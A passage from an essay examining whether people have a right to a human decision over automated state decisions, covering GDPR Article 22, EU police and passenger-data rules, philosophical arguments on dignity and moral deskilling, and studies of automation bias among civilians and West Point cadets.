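Unlike Marek, who had no chance to argue with the drone, people who deal with police, border guards and courts usually survive the encounter, and some of them know things that would have changed the decision. Catherine Taylor, a woman from Arkansas, applied for federal housing assistance but didn't get it because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells her story as the most powerful case for such a right, but argues that no general right to a human decision exists.

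### Article 22

The best-known legal form of the right is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. It gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

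Three exceptions allow an organisation to automate a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition or a right that individuals have to invoke. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022), in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, report that the EU's data protection authorities read it as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can break even if nobody objects. If it is a right that individuals have to invoke, staying silent works much like waiving it. Adams-Prassl (2025), in *Should we ban automated decisions?*, lists the choice between these readings among the basic questions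 that remain open.

The idea is much older than today's AI. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's conduct on automatic processing that profiled their personality, and an EU directive of 1995 contained a forerunner of Article 22. Huq finds that neither had much practical effect, and that there is little record of why anyone wanted the 1995 rule. One commentator suggests it was meant to stop automation from reducing people's role in important decisions, but Huq points out that this restates the rule without explaining it.

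Under official guidance, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having somebody sign whatever the computer produces. The human must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By these standards, an official's signature on 400 arrest recommendations in a shift would probably not count as human involvement.

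The EU is now revising the GDPR. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22, but EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that national governments appeared to have dropped these changes from an early draft. The governments agreed on a negotiating position in October, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, and negotiations with the European Parliament come next.

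### Police and border control

Article 22 wouldn't help a person under arrest, because the GDPR does not cover criminal investigations. A separate directive governs law enforcement. Its Article 11, reproduced in *Chapter II Principles* (2020), requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A country can lift the ban by passing a law with appropriate safeguards, which must include at least a right to obtain human intervention. Consent is not an exception, which seems sensible because a suspect's consent may not mean much. But the minimum safeguards are weaker than those in Article 22, because they don't include a chance to give one's side or a right to contest the decision.

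EU law has stricter rules on human review for some kinds of surveillance. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about automated analysis of phone and internet records, the Court of Justice required a human to re-examine every positive result before the authorities act against anyone. The EU's rules on airline passenger data also require staff to review each match individually, as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) summarises a 2022 ruling that limited the passenger data scheme to what is strictly necessary. According to the commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, staff must follow clear and objective criteria when they check a match, and passengers must be given enough information to decide whether to go to court. EU Reporter adds that the judges also ruled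 out self-learning AI.

The court's stated reason in *La Quadrature du Net* was that automated analysis always involves some margin of error. This justifies human review only as a way to catch errors, but it is a strong reason in the case of passenger data. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* cites the Commission's own finding that five out of six people flagged by the automated analysis were false matches. A far more accurate system would weaken this reason, and human reviewers make mistakes too.

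### Would a human be more accurate?

Huq observes that humans already take part in every machine decision by choosing the design, the data and the goal. A right to a human decision therefore has to be a right to human judgement at a particular time, after the machine has classified the person. Shany and Shereshevsky made a similar point when they denied that a programmer's choice could replace a soldier's. Huq examines four reasons why the timing might matter.

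One argument for a right to a human decision is accuracy. American courts recognise something like a right to an accurate decision, but only in the sense that the system as a whole must keep errors acceptably rare. Software often does better than people by that measure. Huq cites a study by Richard Berk and colleagues of people facing domestic violence charges, which suggested that if software decided whom to release, the share who reoffended could fall from 20 to 10 per cent. Software's errors may fall more heavily on one racial group than another, but so can human errors.

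The obvious counterexample is Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, which he discusses in the Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. Between 2013 and 2015 the software tagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and roughly 85 per cent of these accusations were false. When staff worked with the system, about 44 per cent were false. Human involvement helped here, though he cites other studies in which it made decisions worse. Still, accuracy cannot support a rights-based objection, because under the equal-performance assumption the machine is at least as accurate as a human.

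### The chance to explain

Taylor could have told the housing authority that it had the wrong information. Perhaps the state owes people a chance to take part in decisions about them, and to give reasons.

Huq doubts that taking part in the process has enough value in itself to support a right to a human decision. A hurried official may look down on you or dislike you, and some people would find software less humiliating. He suspects that the demand for a human face is "little more than an aesthetic preference". He also does not think that the state always owes people reasons. The US Supreme Court turns away appeals without explanation, and the designers of a machine have in a sense supplied its reasons in advance. Such general reasons are unlikely to satisfy the bakery owner, who wants to know why the ministry froze her account in particular.

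The argument that people have useful information is harder to answer. He replies that guilty people will appeal too. For example, human reviewers might hear appeals from the owners of the 5,000 accounts that the national system freezes each year. Of the 100 innocent owners, 90 appeal, and so do 1,000 of the 4,900 who are helping attackers. The reviewers believe 80 per cent of the innocent appellants and 10 per cent of the guilty ones, so they release 72 accounts correctly and 100 wrongly. The total number of mistakes rises from 100 to 128.

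But the number of innocent people with frozen accounts has fallen from 100 to 28. Someone who thinks innocent people have a claim against the ministry won't simply add the two kinds of mistake together, so the rise in total mistakes from 100 to 128 doesn't settle whether the appeals are a good idea. They might still be a bad idea, because the 100 wrongly released accounts could pay for attacks, and the potential victims have claims too.

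Huq also says that if a system overlooks facts like Taylor's, its designers should repair it for everyone. They should, but the repair would not get Taylor her housing assistance this month, and complaints like hers are one way designers can learn what needs repair.

None of this shows that the listener has to be human. An AI system could take the bakery owner's statement at night, check it against the company register and release her account by morning. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that this would not be enough. It argues that, in all but the most trivial or routine cases, governments owe people a chance to explain their case, a judgement by a human, an explanation of that judgement and an appeal. It imagines a state that offers disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let software read their social media accounts and stop their benefits without appeal.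 The paper argues that courts should refuse to enforce such a deal even if it would leave the claimants better off. This goes further than Article 22, which allows people to consent explicitly to a fully automated decision.

The chapter concedes that no court of final appeal seems to have ruled on whether a hearing needs a human. It infers the requirement from existing cases, which all involve humans confronting humans, but this is weak evidence because until recently there was no alternative. Its better argument is that a person facing prison should be able to plead with someone who can feel what prison would be like. This argument is instrumental if such feeling leads to fairer sentences. Otherwise, the interest must be in having another person acknowledge what the state is about to do. A defendant facing ten years in prison could plausibly have that interest, but a driver contesting a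 parking fine probably doesn't.

### Gatecrashers and travellers

Another objection is that machines judge people as members of groups rather than as individuals. Philosophers and lawyers discuss a similar worry about statistical evidence through the gatecrasher case, which L. Jonathan Cohen made famous. Suppose a rodeo sells 100 tickets, but 1,000 people are in the stands. The organisers know that 900 climbed the fence, but not which ones. They pick one spectator, Ana, and sue her for the €20 ticket price.

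Civil courts usually decide according to what is more likely than not, and it is 90 per cent likely that Ana didn't pay. Yet most people think she should win. If the evidence is enough to find against her, it is enough to find against everyone in the stands, including the 100 people who bought tickets.

Now suppose a steward says he saw Ana climb the fence. The light was poor, and given all the evidence it is again 90 per cent likely that she didn't pay. Most people would let a court rely on the steward. The probability is the same in both cases, so it can't explain why people treat them differently.

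Huq considers an explanation from David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher. If Ana had paid, the steward probably wouldn't have said that he saw her climb the fence, but the headcount would have been practically the same. The steward's evidence is *sensitive* to what she did, which matters for deterrence. If the court, relying on the headcount, makes everyone in the stands pay €20, people who bought a ticket lose €40 and people who climbed the fence lose only €20, so spectators would learn that it is better not to buy a ticket.

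He answers that deterrence is the state's interest, so it can't be the basis of Ana's complaint. But Ana, like other people, has a closely related interest in being able to keep out of trouble by behaving well, and could reasonably reject a principle that lets courts penalise people whatever they do. This argument passes Healey's test because that interest explains the rule.

Now take Daniel, who lands at an airport where the national system estimates a 90 per cent chance that he is smuggling weapon parts. Border guards detain him. For a rare crime, it takes an extraordinarily accurate system to justify a score like that. Suppose that 1,000 of every million passengers are smugglers and that the system flags 900 of them:

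| Innocent passengers flagged, out of 999,000 | Total flagged | Share of flagged passengers who are smugglers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (about 1 in 10,000) | 1,000 | 90 per cent |
| 4,500 (about 1 in 220) | 5,400 | 17 per cent |

In the bottom row, five out of six flagged passengers are innocent, as in the Commission's figures for real passenger data. Daniel's airport uses the system in the top row, so he is one of 1,000 people with the same score, 100 of whom are innocent.

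Whether the guards wrong him depends partly on what they do next. If they open his suitcase, they are using the statistic to get better evidence, which they will have within ten minutes. But locking him up for a month because of the score would be treating him as the court treated Ana.

It also depends on what went into the score. If the system used Daniel's age, route and cash payment, the score would have been the same even if he had packed only clothes. If it used a scan of his suitcase, the score would probably have been lower. Both computers and humans can produce either kind of evidence. An officer might stop Daniel because she has noticed over twenty years that young men who pay cash for that route are usually smuggling. She would be relying on statistics too, and probably couldn't say how often she is wrong. Handing the case to her would give Daniel a human decision without addressing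 his complaint.

This suggests that it is wrong to punish or confine people on evidence that would be the same whatever they had done, whether a person or a machine relies on it. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whom Huq cites, discusses the idea that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information reasonably available. On that view, Daniel can insist that the guards look in the suitcase and listen to his explanation before they do anything worse, though a scanner could check the suitcase instead of a guard.

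Detaining people for what they might do is a different problem, because there is no past act for the evidence to track. Huq sees no obvious objection to using statistics for predictions, and compares bail decisions with laws on seat belts and vaccination. But a seat-belt law burdens all drivers alike, whereas detention burdens one person. Quarantine is a closer comparison, since health authorities may confine somebody who is only likely to be infectious, but an infection doesn't depend on what the patient decides to do. If the police hold someone because similar people usually commit a crime within the week, they give that person no chance to decide against it. The same objection applies to a judge who refuses bail on a hunch.

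### Effects on everyone else

The remaining ground concerns the consequences for society. Human decisions slow the state down. When the national system made freezing an account almost effortless, freezes rose from 1,000 to 5,000 a year. Huq accepts that there might be an obligation to keep humans involved in drone strikes if this held down the number of strikes without seriously harming the war effort. He also sympathises with the fear that machine learning strengthens organisations that are already powerful, above all the state. Human judges also help the law develop, because they meet cases that lawmakers did not foresee.

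He objects that an individual right is a poor tool for any of this. If 5,000 freezes are too many, parliament can set a limit. People already under pressure from the state are unlikely to restrain it by each demanding a human decision. This seems correct, although it leaves open whether the political community has a claim of its own.

### A right to a better machine?

Huq suggests that people can claim a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" rather than a human one. At a minimum, the tool must not rest on flawed training data and must meet usual industry standards. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality. He would enforce the right mainly through compulsory audits or an ombudsman rather than individual lawsuits. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese suggests that people may one day claim a right to machine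 decisions where these are better than human ones.

A system is calibrated in the statistical sense if 90 of every 100 people it scores at 90 per cent are smugglers. The system at Daniel's airport meets this test and still detains 100 innocent people. Huq doesn't think a mistake by itself shows that the state has wronged anyone, and points out that criminal courts also accept some risk of convicting the innocent. But prisoners can appeal against a wrongful conviction even if the courts are generally excellent, so a claim to a good system doesn't replace a claim to have somebody correct a known mistake.

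He also makes a large exception for decisions that involve moral judgement, which include much of what happens in trials. He argues that machines should not make these decisions because, in 2020, he saw no prospect of their making them well. Language models now discuss moral questions at length, and they may come to do so better than most judges. If his limit is purely technical, it will weaken as AI improves, but if it is a matter of principle, he accepts a right to a human decision in the cases where people care about it most.

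### A judge who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for a reason to keep human judges that would still hold if the technology improved. They argue that in a democracy the people who pass judgement should themselves be open to judgement. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that their places could have been reversed, and this makes the verdict an act of self-government. An AI is not open to judgement in this way, so they say that courts will not be ready for AI jurors until there are also AI defendants.

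This argument identifies an interest in being judged by one's equals, and it would apply even to a flawless machine. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is valuable as a means to other ends, which AI judges might serve differently. Suppose that citizens vote to adopt a system that can convict any of them, including ministers and the engineers who built it. Everyone who chose the system could then be tried by it, although the system itself could not be tried. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could say that a vote held years earlier is no substitute for a juror who has to look at the defendant. Their argument would then depend on when humans exercise judgement, as Shany and Shereshevsky's does.

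The argument also fits some settings better than others. It fits juries well, and police officers fairly well, since other officers can arrest them. It hardly fits the border, where an officer who turns away a foreigner is often a citizen whom the same country could never turn away. If role-reversibility is a right, human border officials already violate it.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that role-reversibility encourages mercy, which they think nobody could automate even in principle. Huq responds to arguments of this kind much as Zając did in the case of soldiers, by saying that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope of it is a poor basis for a right.

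### Has the right failed?

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, considers aims ranging from accuracy to dignity in *The Right to a Human Decision* and concludes that the right in Article 22 "has failed on all counts". He would instead protect human agency by involving people in shaping a system before it makes decisions, letting them challenge its decisions afterwards, and regularly reviewing its overall effects.

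Adams-Prassl finds that regulators and courts across Europe contradict one another on when a decision counts as solely automated, and he thinks the SCHUFA judgment added to the confusion. He also doubts that one rule can suit consumer finance, healthcare and employment alike. These parts of his case are stronger objections to Article 22 than to the claims of a defendant facing prison, because a clumsy statute can fail even if the moral claim behind it is sound.

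Unlike Huq, he gives individual challenges a regular role. This matters to the bakery owner because an audit could find that the national system works very well while her account stayed frozen.

Adams-Prassl would also keep bans on automating certain decisions, such as dismissing an employee. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work already requires a human to take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. A delivery rider therefore has a firmer guarantee than a suspect, who has far more to lose. Article 11 of the police directive lets a country automate even an arrest if it passes a suitable law and provides for human intervention. The best defence of this difference is that an arrest may protect other people, who could be harmed while the police wait for a human to decide.

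## Are the people who stop deciding wronged?

Nadia spent twelve years at the security ministry deciding which bank accounts to freeze. A national AI system now decides this, and a smaller share of the accounts it freezes belong to innocent people. Nadia has kept her salary and now checks that the banks' data arrive in the right format. She no longer decides anything that matters, so she may have a complaint about the change, as may the account owners.

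Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, argues that delegation wrongs the soldiers and police officers who hand decisions to autonomous weapons. He thinks it violates their dignity, and he rejects the more common view that the weapons violate the dignity of the people they kill.

### The right to think

Saxon's argument has roughly five steps:

1. Human dignity depends on the ability to reason and to take responsibility for one's decisions.
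2. People develop this ability by using it, above all by making hard decisions and reflecting on them afterwards.
3. Some decisions involve values that conflict, such as military advantage and the lives of bystanders. Thinking these through is both a right and a responsibility, and few such decisions matter more than whether to kill.
4. Autonomous weapons act too fast for humans to think alongside them, so people who rely on them can neither use the judgement they have nor acquire more.
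5. So handing such decisions to machines violates the dignity of the people who would otherwise make them.

This objection is rights-based because it doesn't assume that machines decide badly. Saxon accepts that AI may one day reason as well as humans or better, and that if weapons make the right decisions under the law, "no harm is done" in a strictly legal sense. He also accepts that keeping soldiers in charge may lead to more deaths, and agrees with Heyns that dignity must sometimes outweigh even the right to life.

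Pilots already leave much of their flying to an autopilot, but Saxon replies that holding an altitude means following a mechanical rule, which normally takes little thought. Saxon would rely more on machines to combine intelligence reports, distribute food in detention centres and even fight at close quarters far from civilians. Humans would keep decisions that balance military necessity against humanity, and would stay closely involved in urban combat. By this standard, Nadia's old job should have stayed with a human if she weighed the threat of an attack against the owner's livelihood, but a machine could have it if she only matched names against a list.

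Saxon bases his legal argument on the rights to freedom of thought and freedom of expression. States may limit expression to protect national security, and he concedes that this can justify the limits that autonomous weapons place on it. But states may never restrict freedom of thought, even in an emergency, so his legal case against delegating security decisions depends almost entirely on that right.

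Delegation probably does not violate that freedom. The right protects people from anyone who would dictate or punish their beliefs, and nobody does either to Nadia. She can think what she likes about every frozen account, but she can no longer act on her conclusions. Saxon admits that fielding these weapons differs from passing a law to repress thought, but he argues that fielding them makes the right pointless in practice, and he compares the effect on society to indoctrination. But indoctrination makes people believe something in particular, whereas the ministry has only stopped asking Nadia for her opinion. If that violated her freedom of thought, giving her job to a colleague would too.

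Without the legal rights, Saxon can still claim that exercising judgement is part of a dignified life. Ferl (2022), reviewing Saxon's later book *Fighting Machines*, reports that he sees a choice between "different dignities": human life in the short term and moral agency in the long term. She objects that soldiers don't always show the moral judgement he ascribes to them, and that he doesn't account for those who committed atrocities in Vietnam. Saxon would probably answer that the value lies in the process of deciding, even when people decide wrongly, though that would be little comfort to the family of someone a soldier wrongly shot.

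### Moral deskilling

The second step of Saxon's argument, that judgement needs practice, is the basis of a separate worry. The philosopher Vallor (2013) warns in *The Future of Military Virtue* that automation could cause *moral deskilling*, in which people lose the ability to make moral decisions well because they no longer make them. Vallor follows Aristotle in holding that people become honest by repeatedly telling the truth. At first they copy someone honest, and eventually they can work out for themselves whom to tell, when and how. Soldiers learn restraint in the same way. Moral skill is necessary for virtue but not sufficient, since people who have it may not bother to use it.

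She imagines a system that defends government networks and requests human approval for each counterattack. The supervisor must know what a proportionate response looks like to be fit to overrule it. Learning this takes years of making such decisions, getting some wrong and being corrected by people who know better. But the system now makes the decisions, so new supervisors can't get that experience. The duty officer who has ten minutes to cancel a freeze may today be a former analyst like Nadia, but in twenty years it will be someone who has never decided whether to freeze an account.

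Part of this worry is instrumental, because unskilled supervisors miss mistakes. How serious that problem is depends on how quickly skills fade. But Vallor thinks the loss would matter even if machines produced equal or better results. She compares it to the decline of handicrafts. It would be sad if no human could make beautiful things any more, even if machines made plenty of them, and she thinks moral skills are worth far more than craft. Military virtue also allows a society to see its soldiers as members of the moral community rather than as hired killers.

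Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects that Vallor treats military virtue as something only war can teach. One of Vallor's own examples is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops during the My Lai massacre of 1968. Hovd points out that Thompson had been a boy scout, was active in his church, and came from a Georgia family that denounced the racism around them. Hovd also retells a story by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger whose sniper team was spotted by villagers in Afghanistan. A girl of five or six then came towards the team, pretending to herd goats while she scouted for the Taliban. The laws of war made her a lawful target, but nobody on the team suggested shooting her, and they probably hadn't learned that restraint in battle.

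Hovd seems right about basic decency, but the objection is less convincing for specialised judgements, such as how many bystanders' lives a bridge is worth, or whether a bakery's odd payments justify cutting off its money. Thompson's upbringing would not have taught him how to make those judgements. A good upbringing may also become less common if people hand over moral decisions in ordinary life too. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, extends her argument to new media and social robots, though she thinks technology could also improve people's moral skills.

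Even if Vallor is right, her argument supports a rights-based objection only if somebody owes it to somebody else, or to themselves, to maintain the skill. People regret the death of a language, for example, without thinking that its last speakers violated anyone's rights.

### What Nadia owes herself

Kant thought we have many duties to ourselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant on What We Owe to Ourselves*, they include cultivating our talents, not drinking too much and avoiding servility. (Kant counted begging and falling into poverty as servile, so not every item on his list is persuasive.) Kantians often base such duties on our humanity, meaning our capacity to set and pursue our own ends. They think this capacity has worth regardless of what we want, so we should develop it and not let it waste away.

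Aylsworth and Castro (2024), in *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?*, use this idea to argue that students should write their own humanities essays. They deny that losing an ability is enough to show that someone has done wrong. Poets passed on the 12,109 lines of the *Odyssey* from memory before the Greeks had an alphabet. Few people could do that now, and most can't grow their own food, but it would waste time for everybody to learn to do everything. Their narrower objection to chatbot essays is that weighing arguments for and against a conclusion helps students develop their humanity itself.

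One of Sticker's objections in *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use* (2026) is that Aylsworth and Castro's argument would oblige every student to specialise in the humanities. Aylsworth and Castro reply to this objection in *Using AI, Using Humanity* (2026). A similar problem arises in Nadia's case, because if making hard security decisions develops our humanity, perhaps we should all become security analysts. That is absurd, so there must be other ways to maintain one's judgement, such as bringing up children or serving on a jury. A Kantian could tell Nadia not to let her judgement wither altogether, but couldn't insist that she exercise it by making security decisions about other people's bank accounts.

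Nadia had a duty to keep her skills sharp while she was in charge of freezing accounts. But *Kantian Duties to the Self Explained and Defended* distinguishes duties *to* oneself from duties to others that merely concern oneself. An airline pilot, for example, owes it to other people to stay sober. Nadia's duty was likewise to the account owners and to the people whom attackers threatened. If the system serves both groups better than she did, they no longer need her to stay in practice.

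### Can people release themselves?

There is also a well-known puzzle about whether anyone can owe themselves anything. If you owe a friend five dollars, the friend can let you off. If Nadia owes it to herself to keep deciding, she can let herself off whenever she likes, and a duty that you can escape at will hardly seems to be a duty. As Hobbes put it, "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* sets out a version that Marcus Singer published in 1959:

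1. If you have a duty to someone, that person has a right against you.
2. Anyone who has a right can give it up and so release the other person.
3. Nobody can release themselves from a duty.
4. So nobody has duties to themselves.

The most common reply is that duties to oneself are real but don't come with rights that one could waive. You can't make your own humanity stop mattering the way you can cancel a debt. This reply may well succeed in defending the duties, but it doesn't support an objection based on rights. If Nadia has no right against herself, she may be living badly when she lets her judgement decay, but she isn't violating anyone's claim.

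The philosopher Paul Schofield suggests that we owe things to our future selves. Suppose Nadia had chosen the easy job at 35 and bitterly regretted it at 55, when she could no longer do anything harder. On his view, she couldn't have waived a duty to her 55-year-old self at 35, because she didn't yet occupy that self's point of view. Critics say this is too strict, because it seems to forbid taking a medicine that cures a serious illness today but will have moderate side effects later.

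Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt, in *Wronging Oneself*, reject Singer's third premise. They argue that we have the same basic rights against ourselves as against anyone else, but that choosing to do something to ourselves normally works like consent. Pinching your own arm is like pinching a friend who has agreed to it. On this view, people who freely and knowingly hand their decisions to a machine do not normally wrong themselves.

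But consent only counts if it is informed, voluntary and competent, and the same should be true of releasing oneself. Suppose the official who signs the national system's arrest recommendations read every file in her first month, was skimming them by the end of the year, and now just signs. She never chose to lose the ability to judge a file for herself. Green similarly argues that people who drift into depending on AI for everything haven't given informed consent, and that we should stop them as we would stop someone from selling themselves into slavery. This comparison is too strong for a single job, since the official, unlike a slave, can resign. But he is right that people who have lost a skill may never have agreed to lose it.

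Saxon thinks even informed consent would not be enough. He cites a case in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Roma parents could not waive their right not to suffer discrimination, because no waiver is valid if it goes against an important public interest. He thinks freedom of thought is such an interest. This argument applies only if delegation interferes with freedom of thought.

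It also fits badly with what some soldiers want. Saxon himself describes how memories of killing haunt veterans, and agrees that autonomous weapons could spare soldiers this. He would still limit their use, even if the limits are paternalistic. But if a soldier has to go on making decisions that she desperately wants to avoid, it is odd to say that this protects *her* right. She seems instead to be carrying a burden for the benefit of society. (Whether a whole society could agree to give up such decisions is a separate question.)

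### Volunteers and people under orders

The ministry ordered Nadia to stop deciding, so it may have wronged her. The puzzle about releasing oneself doesn't arise in her actual situation, because she never chose to stop.

One reply is that nobody has to work for a security ministry, and people who dislike their orders can leave. Saxon responds that humans would still fail to develop the ability to reason about such decisions, and that society would suffer. This may be true, but it shifts the complaint from the individual to society. A better response is that conscripts can't leave. Unlike a volunteer who joins a drone unit knowing that the drones choose their own targets, a conscript in that unit hasn't accepted the arrangement.

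But not even a conscript has an obvious claim to make decisions about *other people*. Suppose Nadia and her colleagues ask to keep deciding 1,000 freezes a year to stay in practice. On the ministry's figures, 50 of those accounts would belong to innocent people, compared with 20 if the system chose them. So each year 30 more innocent people would lose access to their money for the sake of the analysts' moral development. They could fairly complain that the ministry was treating them as a mere means, which Kant prohibits. Hospitals let trainee surgeons operate when an expert would do better, but they do it because future patients will need surgeons, not to improve the trainee's character.

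People under orders have a stronger complaint when they must answer for decisions that they have no real chance to make. The official who signs the arrest recommendations has little more than a minute for each, but if an innocent man goes to jail, her name is on the form. A ministry that orders her to sign, and refuses her the time to read, is using her to shield itself from blame. She has an interest in not bearing guilt for other people's choices. The ministry could meet her complaint by giving her an hour for each file, or by no longer requiring her signature and taking responsibility itself, so the complaint is not always a reason to delegate less.

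### Delegating to people and delegating to machines

Most people have never made a security decision. Suppose the country has 10 million inhabitants and 400 of them used to decide which accounts to freeze. If not making such decisions violates people's dignity, the other 9,999,600 were already victims before anybody built the national system. Saxon cites Dan Zupan's suggestion that soldiers who suspend their private judgement in complex circumstances may be showing moral humility rather than surrendering their moral autonomy. Someone who leaves a decision to a better judge may be using their own judgement well, and it isn't clear why the better judge has to be human.

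Green replies that when we delegate to other people, somebody still knows how to do the job. After the system takes over, the number of people who can competently decide on a freeze eventually falls from 400 to zero. This is an important difference, but it doesn't affect the reasoning powers of the other 9,999,600, who couldn't do the job before either. They lose the chance to turn to a fellow citizen who understands these decisions and could explain them, teach them or take them back from the machine. If delegating to machines wrongs them in a way that delegating to Nadia did not, it must be because of this shared loss, not because the machine has damaged each person's dignity.

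The difference also depends on the task. Green separates deskilling from dependency, which arises when AI does something that no human could do before. Analysts never checked every payment in the country, so they can't lose the skill of doing it. People can also lose moral skills without AI. Vallor notes that armies may train officers to follow legalistic templates and decision trees instead of thinking. If the ministry kept twenty analysts in practice on old cases, somebody would still have the skill, although Vallor doubts that simulations carry enough moral weight to teach it properly.

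### Losing an ability and losing the chance to use it

It helps to compare three pianists. Jonas gives up practising, and ten years later he can't play. He has lost an ability, but nobody has wronged him. Mira plays as well as ever, but her brother has locked her piano in his garage. He has wronged her, because the piano is hers. Petra's contract with an orchestra runs out and the orchestra hires a better pianist. She has lost a chance to play, but she had no claim to the position.

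Nadia is in Petra's position, because the power to freeze accounts belonged to her office, not to her. Denying people the chance to use their judgement violates their rights only if the decision was theirs to make. People have a claim to make many decisions about their own lives, so a state that let an AI choose everyone's spouse would wrong them even if it chose well. Citizens arguably also have a shared claim to decide how their state uses force. If the ministry installed the system without asking them, they have a better complaint than the analysts it replaced.

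Losing an ability doesn't violate a right by itself, but causing someone to lose it may. If a government stopped teaching children to reason so that they would never question its AI, it would wrong them, because they need that ability to run their own lives. Nadia can run hers without knowing how to spot a suspicious payment. Losing an ability can also make a right worthless. If voters decide in twenty years that they want humans to choose which accounts to freeze, they will be entitled to insist on it, but there may be nobody left who can do the job.

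## Do human skill and control in fact decline when AI advises or decides?

Critics of delegation expect officials who rely on a machine to stop checking it and eventually forget how. At the ministry, this could mean that nobody notices when the system goes wrong, and that in twenty years nobody knows how to pick the right accounts. Whether this will happen is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to study it, though more often in doctors than in soldiers or police.

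### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten aircraft from pictures that hid some distinguishing features. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as thoroughly tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

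Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of switching to follow an AI's advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with somewhat more and 16 per cent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

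But switching isn't always a bias, because someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have got 2.5 on average.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. They call the result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

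In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Both figures are low partly because they include trials where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, according to a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been thoroughly tested, but this made little difference to the civilians.

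Whether the adviser was an AI or a human mattered much less to the cadets. This gives some support to Shany and Shereshevsky's view that pressure to follow a machine is no different in kind from the pressures soldiers have always faced, although a suggestion in a survey puts little pressure on anyone.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people distrust machines more often than they trust them too much. The figure is doubtful because the tally seems to include more trials than it should. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But the 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and an AI advised them in about 44 per cent of rounds, which makes roughly 519 trials, almost exactly the 516 in the tally. The tally therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet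 was right, the AI agreed, and the cadet had no reason to change the answer.

The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more credible, but their training may not explain it. They were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent. They also took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed it.

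People have died both from relying too much on automated systems and from rejecting their correct output. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missile systems killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to faulty automated identification and partly to the established practice of leaving the systems on automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

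Better software may make human checks worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to combine an excellent machine with a vigilant human. Of every 50 accounts that the national system freezes, 49 belong to people who are helping attackers and one belongs to someone innocent. A duty officer who has just seen 49 justified freezes is poorly prepared to notice that the fiftieth is a mistake. The officer's veto is likely to add less as the system improves.

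### Does anybody really check?

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight. The policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies expect, and that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty software.

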